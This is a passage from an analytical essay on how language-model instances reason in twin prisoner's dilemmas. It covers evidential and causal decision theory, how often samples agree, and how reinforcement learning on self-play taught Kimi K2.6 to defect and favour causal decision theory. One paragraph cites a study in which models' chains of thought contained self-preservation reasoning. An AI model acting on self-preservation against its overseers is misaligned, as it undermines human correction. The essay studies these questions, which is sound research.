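When the instance is completely certain, the evidential value of slashing depends on how it reached that certainty. If e is exactly zero, even the smallest doubt makes a slash conclusive evidence that the twin slashes too. If w is zero and e is not, a slash can only be an accident. If both are zero, the evidential value is undefined. Spohn's argument that joint holding is an equilibrium corresponds to letting e reach zero before w.

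In Demski's account, w disappears first because his agent knows its own policy when it acts. Slashing is then the only stable choice. He expected advanced AI systems to achieve this self-knowledge because of theoretical results such as logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own outputs.

The experiments on self-prediction give an evidential theorist some reason to disagree about current models. An instance that has just written "I should hold" may be almost certain that its next word will be HOLD, yet still be unsure what most other runs of the model choose. In that case w is larger than e and holding is stable. But this defence depends on the instance not knowing what the other runs choose, which it could learn from a log of them.

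### Reading one's own log

Oesterheld adapted his remark that "lack of knowledge is evidential power" from Paul Almond. In his story, a postal worker leaves all the players worse off by telling them what the others will do. This raises the question of whether an evidential theorist should avoid reading her own log.

Suppose that holding lowers an instance's payoff by 1 and raises its neighbour's by 10, and that the instance has a uniform prior over p. It can open a log of 100 earlier runs, which its twin can't see. If it reads the log, ρ drops to about 0.01 and it slashes. Because it doesn't yet know what the log will show, it expects a payoff of 10 × 1/2 = 5 from reading and slashing. If it leaves the log closed and holds, it expects 10 × 2/3 − 1 = 5.67. Assuming that reading isn't itself evidence about p, the instance should be willing to give up as much as 0.67 to keep the log closed.

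At the standard fair, the same calculation can favour reading the log. An instance with the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior expects 0.83 if it holds without reading and 1.00 if it reads and then slashes. Reading helps because, once the instance has read the log, slashing is no longer evidence that the twin will slash too.

If both instances can open the log, one instance's decision to read it is probably also evidence about whether its twin will. If both read a long log, both slash and earn nothing. When the choices to read are strongly correlated, an evidential theorist leaves the log closed in both games.

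This conflicts with a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent who will use it rationally. His proof assumes that the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states, but evidential theorists think they can. A causal theorist has no reason to avoid the log, since she slashes no matter what it shows.

Many people will think that giving something up to stay ignorant counts against evidential theory. Doing so is easier to defend when both instances have the log, because pairs that don't read it do better. When only one has it, the twin acts the same way whether or not the instance looks, so the instance gives up 0.67 and gains only a more favourable estimate.

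Oesterheld's solution is updateless. If all the players in his story had committed to cooperating whatever they heard, the postal worker's prediction that nearly everyone will defect could no longer be self-fulfilling. An instance with this commitment could safely read its log, because it would cooperate whatever the log showed.

For twins, however, the log also records whether the model keeps such commitments. If earlier instances faced the same choice and only 5 of 100 held, most evidently had no such commitment or didn't keep it. An instance that still holds because "we" would have committed to holding is relying on an agreement its twin will probably break.

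### A test with measured frequencies

Researchers could test how much of this applies to real models by telling instances their own measured frequency. They would first run a prompt many times and record how often the model holds. New instances would then get the same prompt with the record added, and each would know that its twin had the same record. If holding costs 1 and brings the neighbour 10, different ways of reasoning predict different choices:

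| How the instance reasons | No record | 500 runs, 5% held | 500 runs, 95% held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | slash | slash | slash |
| Evidential, with a uniform prior | hold | slash | slash |
| Chooses one policy for both twins | hold | hold | hold |
| Does what it expects the twin to do | depends on its expectation | slash | hold |

Varying the length of the record would be especially informative. An evidential theorist with a uniform prior holds after seeing 4 holds in 5 runs but slashes after seeing 400 in 500, the same share. An instance that cooperates only because it expects cooperation should respond to both records in much the same way. Researchers could also show some instances the record of an unrelated model. That record should have little effect on an evidential theorist's choice, so a large effect would suggest that the instances were reacting to the number itself.

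Before seeing any record, the instances should also state their estimate of p and how sure they are of it. Otherwise an instance that slashes because it rejects evidential reasoning would look the same as one that slashes because it wrongly believes it knows p.

The added record may change p. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, and the models' self-descriptions partly reflected how they had behaved before.

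The researchers could deal with this by telling different groups of instances different frequencies f and measuring the share h(f) of each group that then holds. A report is accurate only where h(f) = f, and if h is continuous there is at least one such point. The only accurate report is 0% if instances slash whenever they know their frequency, and 100% if they hold whatever they read. If instances tend to copy the number, several frequencies could be accurate, and the researchers' choice of which to announce would partly determine how often the model cooperates.

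## Different reasoning, same decision: what agreement between samples shows

Twins at the fair will usually write different chains of thought, because the sampler draws different words for each, but both may still end on HOLD. How strongly one card is evidence about the other depends on how often twins agree and on what the instance believed about p beforehand.

### Agreement and evidence

Suppose an instance knows that the model holds with probability p = 0.95. Twins then agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, but the correlation ρ between their actions is 0, because the twin has a 95% chance of holding whether or not this instance holds. Now suppose the instance thinks p is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05. Twins still agree 90.5% of the time at either value, but ρ is 0.81.

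| What the instance believes | Twins agree | Twin holds if I hold | Twin holds if I slash | Evidential choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.95 | 90.5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | slash |
| p is 0.95 or 0.05, equally likely | 90.5% | 0.905 | 0.095 | hold |

To get from agreement to ρ, we also need m, the probability of holding that the instance expects before it acts. Two unrelated cards that each show HOLD with probability m would differ with probability 2m(1 − m). If twins differ with probability D, then

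ρ = 1 − D / [2m(1 − m)]

In both rows, the probability D that the two cards differ is 0.095. If the instance knows that p is 0.95, unrelated cards would differ just as often, so ρ is 1 − 0.095/0.095 = 0. If m is 0.5, unrelated cards would differ half the time, so ρ is 1 − 0.095/0.5 = 0.81.

### Why different reasoning can reach one answer

Suppose there is a strong argument for one of the two cards. Each instance finds it with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks either card with equal probability. If the argument favours holding, p is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and if it favours slashing, p is 0.05. An instance that hasn't started to reason doesn't know which card the argument favours, so it has the prior in the second row of the table. Here ρ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the chance that both twins find the argument.

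Similarly, someone facing a hard sum doesn't know the answer yet but expects another competent person to get the same one, perhaps by a different method. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used this idea in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), sampling several chains of thought for each problem and taking the most common answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) applies it within a single chain by restarting the model from intermediate points. The most common of the resulting answers is right more often than the chain's original answer.

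If samples with different openings all end on HOLD, the cause is probably something they share, such as the prompt or the weights, rather than a chance phrase in one of them. That cause could be a good argument, but it could also be a habit of choosing whichever option the prompt lists first. An instance without information about the habit would have the same kind of prior.

The cause of a decision also doesn't have to appear in the text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reasons models state affect what they do, by repeatedly regenerating the text that follows a given sentence. In the scenarios studied, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision. Two chains of thought that give different reasons may therefore share an underlying cause.

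The comparison with an unsolved sum works less well for a famous problem. Both the dominance argument and the argument that copies choose alike appear many times in models' training data. If an instance can already predict which argument its model usually accepts, it is in the first row of the table, and its own conclusion adds little evidence about its twin's choice.

### How often repeated samples agree

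Several recent studies have put the same question to a model more than once. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two answers to each logic problem in a set. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tests eight models on forced choices between values at temperature 0. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions about healthcare ten times each, on five- or seven-point scales.

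| Question | What was measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at fault? | Same verdict in all three runs | 86.6% (DeepSeek V3) | 96.1% (GPT-4.1) |
| Logic problems | Same answer in both runs | 64.8% (Qwen3.5-9B) | 96.4% (GPT-4.1) |
| Choices between values | Same choice when repeated | 91.7% | 98.6% |
| Healthcare judgements | Share of runs giving the most common answer (median model) | 63%, on one question | 84%, on another |

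We can roughly estimate ρ for the forum conflicts by combining these figures with how often verdicts blame only the other person. If DeepSeek V3 gives three identical verdicts 86.6% of the time, any two of its verdicts differ about 9% of the time. Across all four models, about 56% of verdicts blame only the other person. At that rate, two unrelated verdicts would differ on whether to do so 49% of the time, so ρ for DeepSeek V3 is at least about 0.8. The same calculation gives about 0.95 for GPT-4.1.

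*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation, a statistic of the same form as ρ. Each model answered two survey questions as each of 340 real respondents, ten times per respondent. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between respondents rather than between runs. It was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other for GPT-5.4-mini, about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash.

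Both sets of figures apply to someone who knows how the model generally answers but hasn't seen the case, whereas an instance has read its prompt. If the prompt describes an obvious wrong, or a respondent with strong opinions, the instance can guess most samples' answers before it reasons, so these figures overstate how much evidence its own answer adds.

Samples from the same model tend to disagree when the arguments are balanced. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts on each of 200 conflicts and found that small changes to the story most often reversed the verdict in the conflicts where verdicts were mixed. In tests by Kundu and colleagues, a model's samples disagreed mostly near the similarity score at which the model switched from defecting to cooperating. Before its training in twin prisoner's dilemmas, Kimi K2.6 favored causal over evidential decision theory in 118 of 997 samples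 when asked to take into account a survey of one internet forum (*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*).

Samples also disagree when there is no strong argument for any one choice. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a test that ran each trading scenario three times. Claude Fable 5 changed which asset it traded, or whether it bought or sold, in 35% of cases, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. The models' picks ranked no better than chance, so there was probably no strong argument that could have led the samples to agree.

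The agreement rate also depends on what the prompt asks for. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When matching answers were rewarded, two independent copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When different answers were rewarded, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. A higher temperature reduced agreement in every condition. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on the outcomes.

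Models that answer the same prompt consistently often change their answers when it is reworded. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, retelling the same dilemma with a different story changed 31% to 43% of choices, even though the models rarely changed their answers to an identical prompt. Agreement between instances with differently worded prompts is therefore likely to be much lower than the rates for repeated identical prompts suggest.

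Small samples can also make a model look more decided than it is. If a model chooses one action with probability 0.95, ten samples will all show that action about 60% of the time.

### Three sources of variation in the action

Let q be the probability that an instance posts HOLD once it has finished a particular chain of thought. The model's p is the average of q over all the chains it might write. The variance of the instance's card then has three parts:

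m(1 − m) = Var(p) + E[Var(q | p)] + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(p) comes from not knowing the shared distribution. E[Var(q | p)] comes from differences between the chains that one distribution produces, and E[q(1 − q)] comes from sampling the answer after the chain is complete.

Suppose every finished chain clearly supports one card, and the instance then posts that card 99% of the time. For p to be 0.95, about 96% of chains must support holding. The variance divides as follows:

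| Source of variance | p is 0.95 | p is 0.95 or 0.05, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing p | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Differences between chains | 0.0376 | 0.0376 |
| The answer after a finished chain | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Total | 0.0475 | 0.2500 |

As before, ρ is the top row's share of the total. Someone who runs a single prompt many times can measure only the two rows below the top one.

Researchers can separate those two rows by sampling several chains for each prompt and several answers for each chain. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proposes the same sampling, but to improve accuracy. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used five chains per prompt and five answers per chain. They found that fixing the chain greatly reduced the variation in a model's decision, so most of the variation within a prompt came from differences between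 chains. Twins don't share a chain, so this finding doesn't make one twin's card better evidence about the other's.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about three quarters of the variance across many tasks and systems to factors such as the difficulty of each item and how well a system suits it. About a quarter remains unexplained. Differences between whole reruns account for only about 1%, but single answers may still be unstable, because a lucky draw on one item hardly changes the average of a whole rerun. Most of the randomness in single answers is probably in the unexplained quarter.

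### When the evidence arrives

An instance gets evidence about p while it reasons, as well as when it posts its card. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's likely answer changes during reasoning. They stop a chain of reasoning every 16 tokens, sample 16 fresh continuations from that point and record the answers, which gives a series of distributions p₀, p₁, p₂, and so on. Twins share p₀, the distribution before any reasoning, but each later distribution belongs to a single instance because it depends on the words that instance has already drawn.

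We can follow the evidence through the example in which p is 0.95 or 0.05. Suppose that chains that will end up supporting holding lean towards it at the halfway point 75% of the time, and that the other chains do so 25% of the time. For an instance whose reasoning goes in favour of holding, the probabilities are:

| Point in the run | This instance will hold | Twin holds if I hold | Twin holds if I slash |
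|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Halfway, leaning towards holding | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning finished, in favour of holding | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Halfway through the reasoning, the card is still strong evidence about the twin, because it will reflect how the rest of the reasoning goes. Once the reasoning is finished, the card adds no further evidence. The instance still expects its twin to hold, but it would expect this even if it slashed, so holding is worth 0.83 and slashing 1.83. This is a tickle defence within a single run, where the finished reasoning is the tickle.

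The result assumes that any version of the model would post HOLD 99% of the time after such a chain. But a model that usually slashes might follow a chain in favour of holding only 60% of the time. Slashing after such a chain would then be evidence that the model usually slashes, and the chance that the twin holds would fall to 0.37. Holding would be worth 0.85 and slashing 0.75, so an evidential theorist would still hold. The finished reasoning screens off the card only if the card reveals nothing more about the model.

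How early the reasoning settles the answer varies with the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen models after every sentence and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B ever changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. On the other questions, its final answer was the same one it would have given without any reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues took the initial answer to be the most probable option given the prompt alone, so a twin would start from the same answer.

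In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from the models' internal activity. On questions that mainly required recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, well before the written text revealed it. On hard science questions, their accuracy rose gradually as the reasoning went on.

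How long an instance's card stays informative depends on what the instance knows at each point. If its evidence includes everything its network encodes, the card may stop being informative within a few sentences on an easy question. If its evidence is only what it has written or could report, the card stays informative for longer. Under evidential theory, an agent conditions on what it knows, but the theory doesn't specify which of these counts as an instance's knowledge. The studies of self-prediction support the narrower reading, since models often can't report their own tendencies accurately.

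Twins may also reach the same answer at different speeds. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) finds that a model typically needs five or fewer of its reasoning steps, but that DeepSeek-R1 may solve a problem quickly in one sample and struggle with it at length in another. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues count a chain of reasoning as *committed* once one answer's probability stays above 80%. Commitment time varied more between chains from the same model on the same task than between models or between tasks. Instruction-tuned models committed earlier than base models, and a higher temperature delayed commitment.

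One of Kimi's published chains of thought about the fair shows how late an answer can change. It starts with the dominance argument and concludes that both stalls will probably slash. It then switches to HOLD because an identical instance would reason identically. Near the end it considers that different random seeds might make slashing safer, but it keeps to HOLD. If that instance had predicted its twin's card from its own opening paragraphs, it would have predicted that the twin would slash, yet it went on to post HOLD itself.

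### Updating on the next action or the whole policy

If the evidence arrives gradually, an evidential agent has to decide at each step which of its actions to count as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes two natural answers. An *action-evidential* agent updates only on its next action. A *policy-evidential* agent also updates on what it plans to do later, including in situations that may never arise. Causal theory has only one version, because a causal agent never treats its own choice as evidence.

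In their example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Either kind of evidential agent would refuse to pet the kitten, since petting it would be a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent counts this refusal in advance as a sign that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count the refusal until it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

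To apply this to a twin, we can treat the chain of thought as something the instance observes, because the sampler draws it, and the card as the instance's only action. With the numbers above, and assuming again that a finished chain screens off the card, two possible plans have these values before the reasoning starts:

| Plan | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, whatever the reasoning supports | 0 | 0.81 |
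| Slash, whatever the reasoning supports | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The action-evidential agent thinks its reasoning is equally likely to support either card, so it gives its twin an even chance of holding whichever plan it considers. The policy-evidential agent treats a plan to hold as evidence that its reasoning will support holding and that its twin will hold too.

But the policy-evidential agent doesn't carry out the plan it rates higher, because Everitt and colleagues allow only plans whose every step the agent will still prefer when it reaches that step. Once the reasoning is finished, the card is the only step left, and with one step left the two rules always agree. Here, both lead the agent to slash. The same thing happens in their version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the closed box first. Both kinds of agent would take both boxes after looking, so both prefer not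 to look. To hold after finishing its reasoning, an instance would need an updateless policy, which sets aside what the reasoning has revealed.

An instance might therefore prefer to answer without reasoning, if it could do so with the same p and if the choice to skip reasoning were not itself evidence. Holding at once is worth 0.81, so the policy-evidential agent would choose it over reasoning and then slashing, which it values at only 0.19. The action-evidential agent values reasoning and then slashing at 1.00, so it would rather reason. If holding brought the neighbour 10 instead of 2, holding at once would be worth 8.05 and reasoning first would be worth only 5, so the action-evidential agent would also skip the reasoning.

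We could instead treat every sentence of the reasoning as an action the instance chooses. The instance then learns nothing new until the fair opens, so the two rules agree throughout. Both give the highest value, 1.83, to writing a case for holding and then slashing, because the written case is evidence that the twin will hold and costs nothing. This advice defeats itself, because if instances followed it, chains in favour of holding would no longer end in HOLD 99% of the time, and both stalls would earn nothing. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's model of its own behaviour is accurate where it matters, but here it would not be.

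If an instance knows p, their framework gives the same result as Demski's theorem, because action-evidential and causal agents agree whenever they are certain of the hidden state that influences their actions.

### Measurements that would settle more

Two samples per prompt would be enough to estimate ρ. Sampling twice from each of several hundred variants of the fair would give the disagreement rate, D, and the average rate of holding, m. From these we could estimate ρ for an instance that can't tell the variants apart.

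A real instance can partly tell the prompts apart, so the researchers should also ask each instance, before it reasons, how likely the model is to hold. They can then compute ρ for each group of prompts with similar forecasts.

To test whether finished reasoning screens off the card, the researchers would collect chains that clearly support holding and pick out the few that still end in SLASH. They would then sample the same prompts again. If the new samples hold as often as they do on prompts where a similar chain ended in HOLD, the card gave no evidence about the twin beyond what the reasoning gave. If they hold less often, the card did give further evidence. Repeating the comparison with chains cut off at earlier points would show when the reasoning replaces the card as the main evidence.

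## What reinforcement learning rewards: the sample or the shared policy

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they answer a version of the philosophical question of whether an instance chooses only its own card or a policy for every instance. They usually sample several answers to a prompt, score each one, and adjust the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more probable. Although they score the samples individually, every instance shares the adjusted weights. If the scores also depend on p, the probability that the model cooperates, this method can push p down even when a higher p would raise every score.

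### A reward of 10p − x

A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* explains this with a version of Newcomb's problem. Here p is the model's probability of taking only the closed box, and x is 1 if this particular sample does so and 0 if it takes both boxes. The reward is

10p − x

The term 10p is the money in the closed box, which depends on what the predictor expects the model to do. Subtracting x accounts for the smaller sum that a one-boxer leaves behind.

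On average the model earns 10p − p = 9p, so the best policy is p = 1. But all the samples in a group come from the same weights, so they share one p. If p is 0.7, samples that take one box score 6 and samples that take both score 7. The group average is 6.3, so the update makes one-boxing less likely. If p falls to 0.6, the scores are 5 and 6, and two-boxing still scores 1 more. This continues until the model hardly ever takes one box and earns almost nothing.

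We can see what goes missing by comparing two slopes. Let θ be the logit of one-boxing minus the logit of two-boxing, so that p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p). The average reward then rises at the rate

9p(1 − p)

A standard training algorithm estimates a different quantity. It multiplies each sample's reward by the rate at which θ raises the log probability of that sample, which is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing. The average is

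p × (10p − 1) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p × (−p) = −p(1 − p)

At p = 0.7, the true slope is 1.89 and the estimate is −0.21. The difference is 10p(1 − p), the effect of the weights on the money in the box. The algorithm leaves this effect out because it treats the reward for each action as fixed.

The standard fair has the same structure. If a stall's twin holds with probability p, the stall earns an average of 2p − x, where x is 1 if its own card shows HOLD and 0 otherwise. Slashing therefore always earns 1 more than holding, although both stalls would earn the most if they always held (p = 1).

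### What a learning agent can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result about environments in which rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. One of its examples is a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which day it is, so careful driving may do better in the experiment. But once such cars are common and known to be careful, people cut them off more often, and careful driving becomes slower than it was in the experiment.

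The agents in the theorem are *value-based*, meaning that they estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable. If another action earned more reward under that policy, the agent would eventually shift toward that action. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as Jeffrey's "decision" and the sampled action as the act that carries it out.

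In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, but only the second policy is ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, so the agent at the fair can only settle on slashing.

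| Problem | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always take one box | always take both |
| Standard fair | always hold | always slash |
| Death in Damascus | each city half the time | each city half the time |
| Pays 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, otherwise 0 | always a | always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 |

The third row shows that learning from single actions doesn't always conflict with the best shared policy. In the fourth row, an agent could settle on b and earn half the possible reward.

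The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent settles on any policy. Bell and colleagues construct a game with three actions in which one common type of agent almost surely never does, and in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where a loss gives a reward of −10, their simulated agents kept changing their preferred move. The result also depends on exploration, because an agent that stops trying two-boxing may never learn that it earns more reward, and so can settle on one-boxing. The theorem covers only value-based agents that don't build a model of their environment. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, for later work. The experiment in the note on Kimi used a method of this kind, so the calculation with 10p − x applies to it more directly than the theorem does.

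The predictor also has to respond to the policy. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, so samples that take one box score higher and ordinary reinforcement learning teaches one-boxing. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same point about twins that share their random draws. Every sample that holds would meet a twin that holds and score 1, while those that slash would score 0, so training would favour holding.

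### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

The note on Kimi, a 2026 post, tests this on a large language model with independent draws. Each of its 32 prompts sets up a single prisoner's dilemma between the instance reading it and another instance with the same weights and prompt. One prompt is the example of the two stalls at the fair. Others involve fishing boats, rival ministries or satellites that share a radio channel. In some, the payoffs depend on a small creative task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counts as cooperation. The payoff for defecting alone is 2 in half the prompts and 10 in the other half. None of the prompts contains words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

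At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15, and the update depended on how far this score was above or below the average of the 16 scores. Training ran for 70 steps, until Kimi's behaviour stopped changing, and produced about 36,000 answers.

An answer that cooperates can never score above its group's average. Suppose that k of n answers hold. One that holds meets k − 1 others that hold and n − k that slash, while one that slashes meets k that hold and n − k − 1 that slash. With T, R, P and S as before, their total payoffs are

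holding: (k − 1)R + (n − k)S

slashing: kT + (n − k − 1)P

and the second exceeds the first by

k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S)

Every term is positive or zero in a prisoner's dilemma. With the standard payoffs the sum is n + 1, so in a group of 16, slashing leads by 17/15, or about 1.13, however many answers hold:

| Answers that hold | Score for holding | Score for slashing | Group average |
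|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lead is slightly more than 1 because no answer plays against itself, so an answer that holds faces one fewer cooperator than an answer that doesn't. In the same way, drawing a HOLD card from a hat leaves one fewer for everyone else.

When all 16 answers agree, each one's score equals the average and the update changes nothing, so a model that always held would keep holding. But if the model holds with probability p = 0.95, a group of 16 contains at least one slash 56% of the time, and that slash gets a high score. Kimi's cooperation rates varied from prompt to prompt before training. Because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, training on one prompt could also change Kimi's answers to the others.

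The note compares every answer with every other because this takes little compute and is stable. If the answers were paired off instead, a group of four might happen to pair its two cooperators together and its two defectors together, and that update would favour cooperation. Such accidents would slow training without changing its average direction.

### From playing the game to endorsing a theory

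Unsurprisingly, this training taught Kimi to defect. The note's main question was whether it would also change Kimi's answers about decision theory. In 1,000 samples asking for the correct theory, Kimi chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often after training as before. Its other answers mostly favoured functional or updateless theory rather than evidential theory.

The note also uses DTBench, a set of decision theory questions that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. It includes 130 questions about attitudes, and a model's answer to each can agree with evidential theory, causal theory, both or neither. After training, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 changed the other way. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven toward causal theory would occur about five times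 in a million.

Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so Kimi had learned something broader than a habit of defecting against twins. Of the other questions, seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts (games in which cooperation pays only if others cooperate too) and three were abstract. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the benchmark's factual and reasoning questions correctly, so it had not simply forgotten how the theories work.

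The change was uneven, though. Before training, Kimi never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times. But it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training, when asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many people favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in that game. On the question that cites a survey of the forum's users, the share of answers favouring causal theory rose from 12% to 25%, still a minority. One commenter doubts that such answers reveal a stable preference and thinks models mostly say what they expect the person asking to want.

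Some of the prompts' wording may also have pushed Kimi toward the causal view. Four of the prompts state that the instance's choice has no direct or causal effect on the other instance's choice and that the two need not match. Kimi may have learned partly from reasoning that repeated these sentences. Training on the same prompts without those sentences would show how much they matter.

According to the note, the experiment shows only that such an effect is possible, and companies are very unlikely to train their models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary training with several agents might produce similar pressure. That pressure could be much weaker and noisier, but companies might train for far more than 70 steps. They might also easily override the effect by training a model towards the decision theory they want. The note doesn't estimate how large the effect would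 be in practice. Stronger models have so far leaned away from causal decision theory, and one of DTBench's developers took this as a sign that companies are not yet doing much training of the relevant kind.

### Does falling reward mean the algorithm is faulty?

Kimi's average reward fell during training, which started an argument in the comments. One reader thought that reinforcement learning is meant to increase reward, so an algorithm that lowers a model's reward from about 0.95 to 0.001 must be badly broken. The reader compared this to an agent learning to pull the worse of two levers.

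Others replied that the algorithm improves the policy on the assumption that the other copies stay as they are. Suppose the original model holds 90% of the time at the standard fair and the trained model never does:

| | Against the original model | Against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trained model | 1.8 | 0 |

Training doubled the payoff against the original model, but the average payoff fell because the opponent changed along with the player. One defender of the method added that theory predicts this result for all the standard algorithms, so it isn't a sign of a programming error.

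Using raw scores instead of subtracting the group's average would not remove the lead of slashing. Another reader suspected the subtraction because it makes a group in which everyone cooperates look the same as one in which everyone defects. But if 12 of 16 answers are "hold", both cards have positive raw scores, and the update pushes both upwards. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so the shared part of the push cancels out and slashing keeps its lead. On average, the update has the same direction as with the subtraction, but more noise.

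Both sides are partly right. The algorithm did what it was designed to do, so the falling average reward doesn't show that anyone made a mistake in writing it. But it is good evidence that a developer who wants copies of a model to do well together has chosen the wrong algorithm. This evidence is imperfect because the average can rise at first. When defecting alone earns a reward of 10, the best shared policy is p = 9/16, so as p drops from 1, the average reward rises until p reaches 9/16 and only then falls.

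### Rewarding the team or the whole model

In the comments, the note's author suggests fixing this by reinforcing each answer according to its team's total reward. At the standard fair, the total is 2 if both stalls hold, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Holding always adds 1 to the total, so training now raises p.

Scoring answers by the team's total also works when the best policy is a mixture. If slashing alone pays 10, the total is 2 when both twins hold, 9 when they differ and 0 when both slash. If the policy holds with probability p, an answer that holds brings the team 9 − 7p on average, and one that slashes brings 9p. Holding gives the higher average when p is below 9/16 and slashing does when p is above it, so training moves p towards 9/16, the best shared policy, from either side. The update now includes the effect that individual scores left out, because it credits each twin's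 answer for its effect on the total.

The author thinks AI companies probably already do something like this when they train groups of agents to work on one task. But a team reward changes what the training rewards. A stall that earns the total has a reason to hold even under causal decision theory, since its own card adds 1 to that total whatever its twin does. Training of this kind could therefore produce agents that cooperate with their copies without moving them away from causal reasoning. It also doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has no payoff to share.

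A developer could instead score whole versions of a model. In *evolution strategies*, which some commenters bring up, the developer makes many slightly altered copies of the weights, tests each, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. With the reward 10p − x, a version with p = 0.8 earns 7.2 on average and a version with p = 0.6 earns 5.4, so p rises. For twins, the result depends on whether both run on the same altered weights. If they do, the 0.8 version earns 0.8 at the standard fair and the 0.6 version earns 0.6, so holding becomes more likely. If each version instead meets a twin that holds 70% of the time regardless, the 0.8 version earns 0.6 and the 0.6 version earns 0.8, so slashing becomes more likely.

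Selection among companies' models could work in the same direction as the first case. One commenter imagines Kimi, Qwen and Gemma as separate populations. Defectors do better within each one, but the most cooperative population does better as a whole and may displace the others. Nobody in the discussion could say which effect would be stronger.

Bell and colleagues also mention the possibility of an agent that learns to predict the reward of a whole policy rather than of each action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and presents an agent for small problems in which the reward may depend on the policy. Neither approach is yet a way to train large language models.

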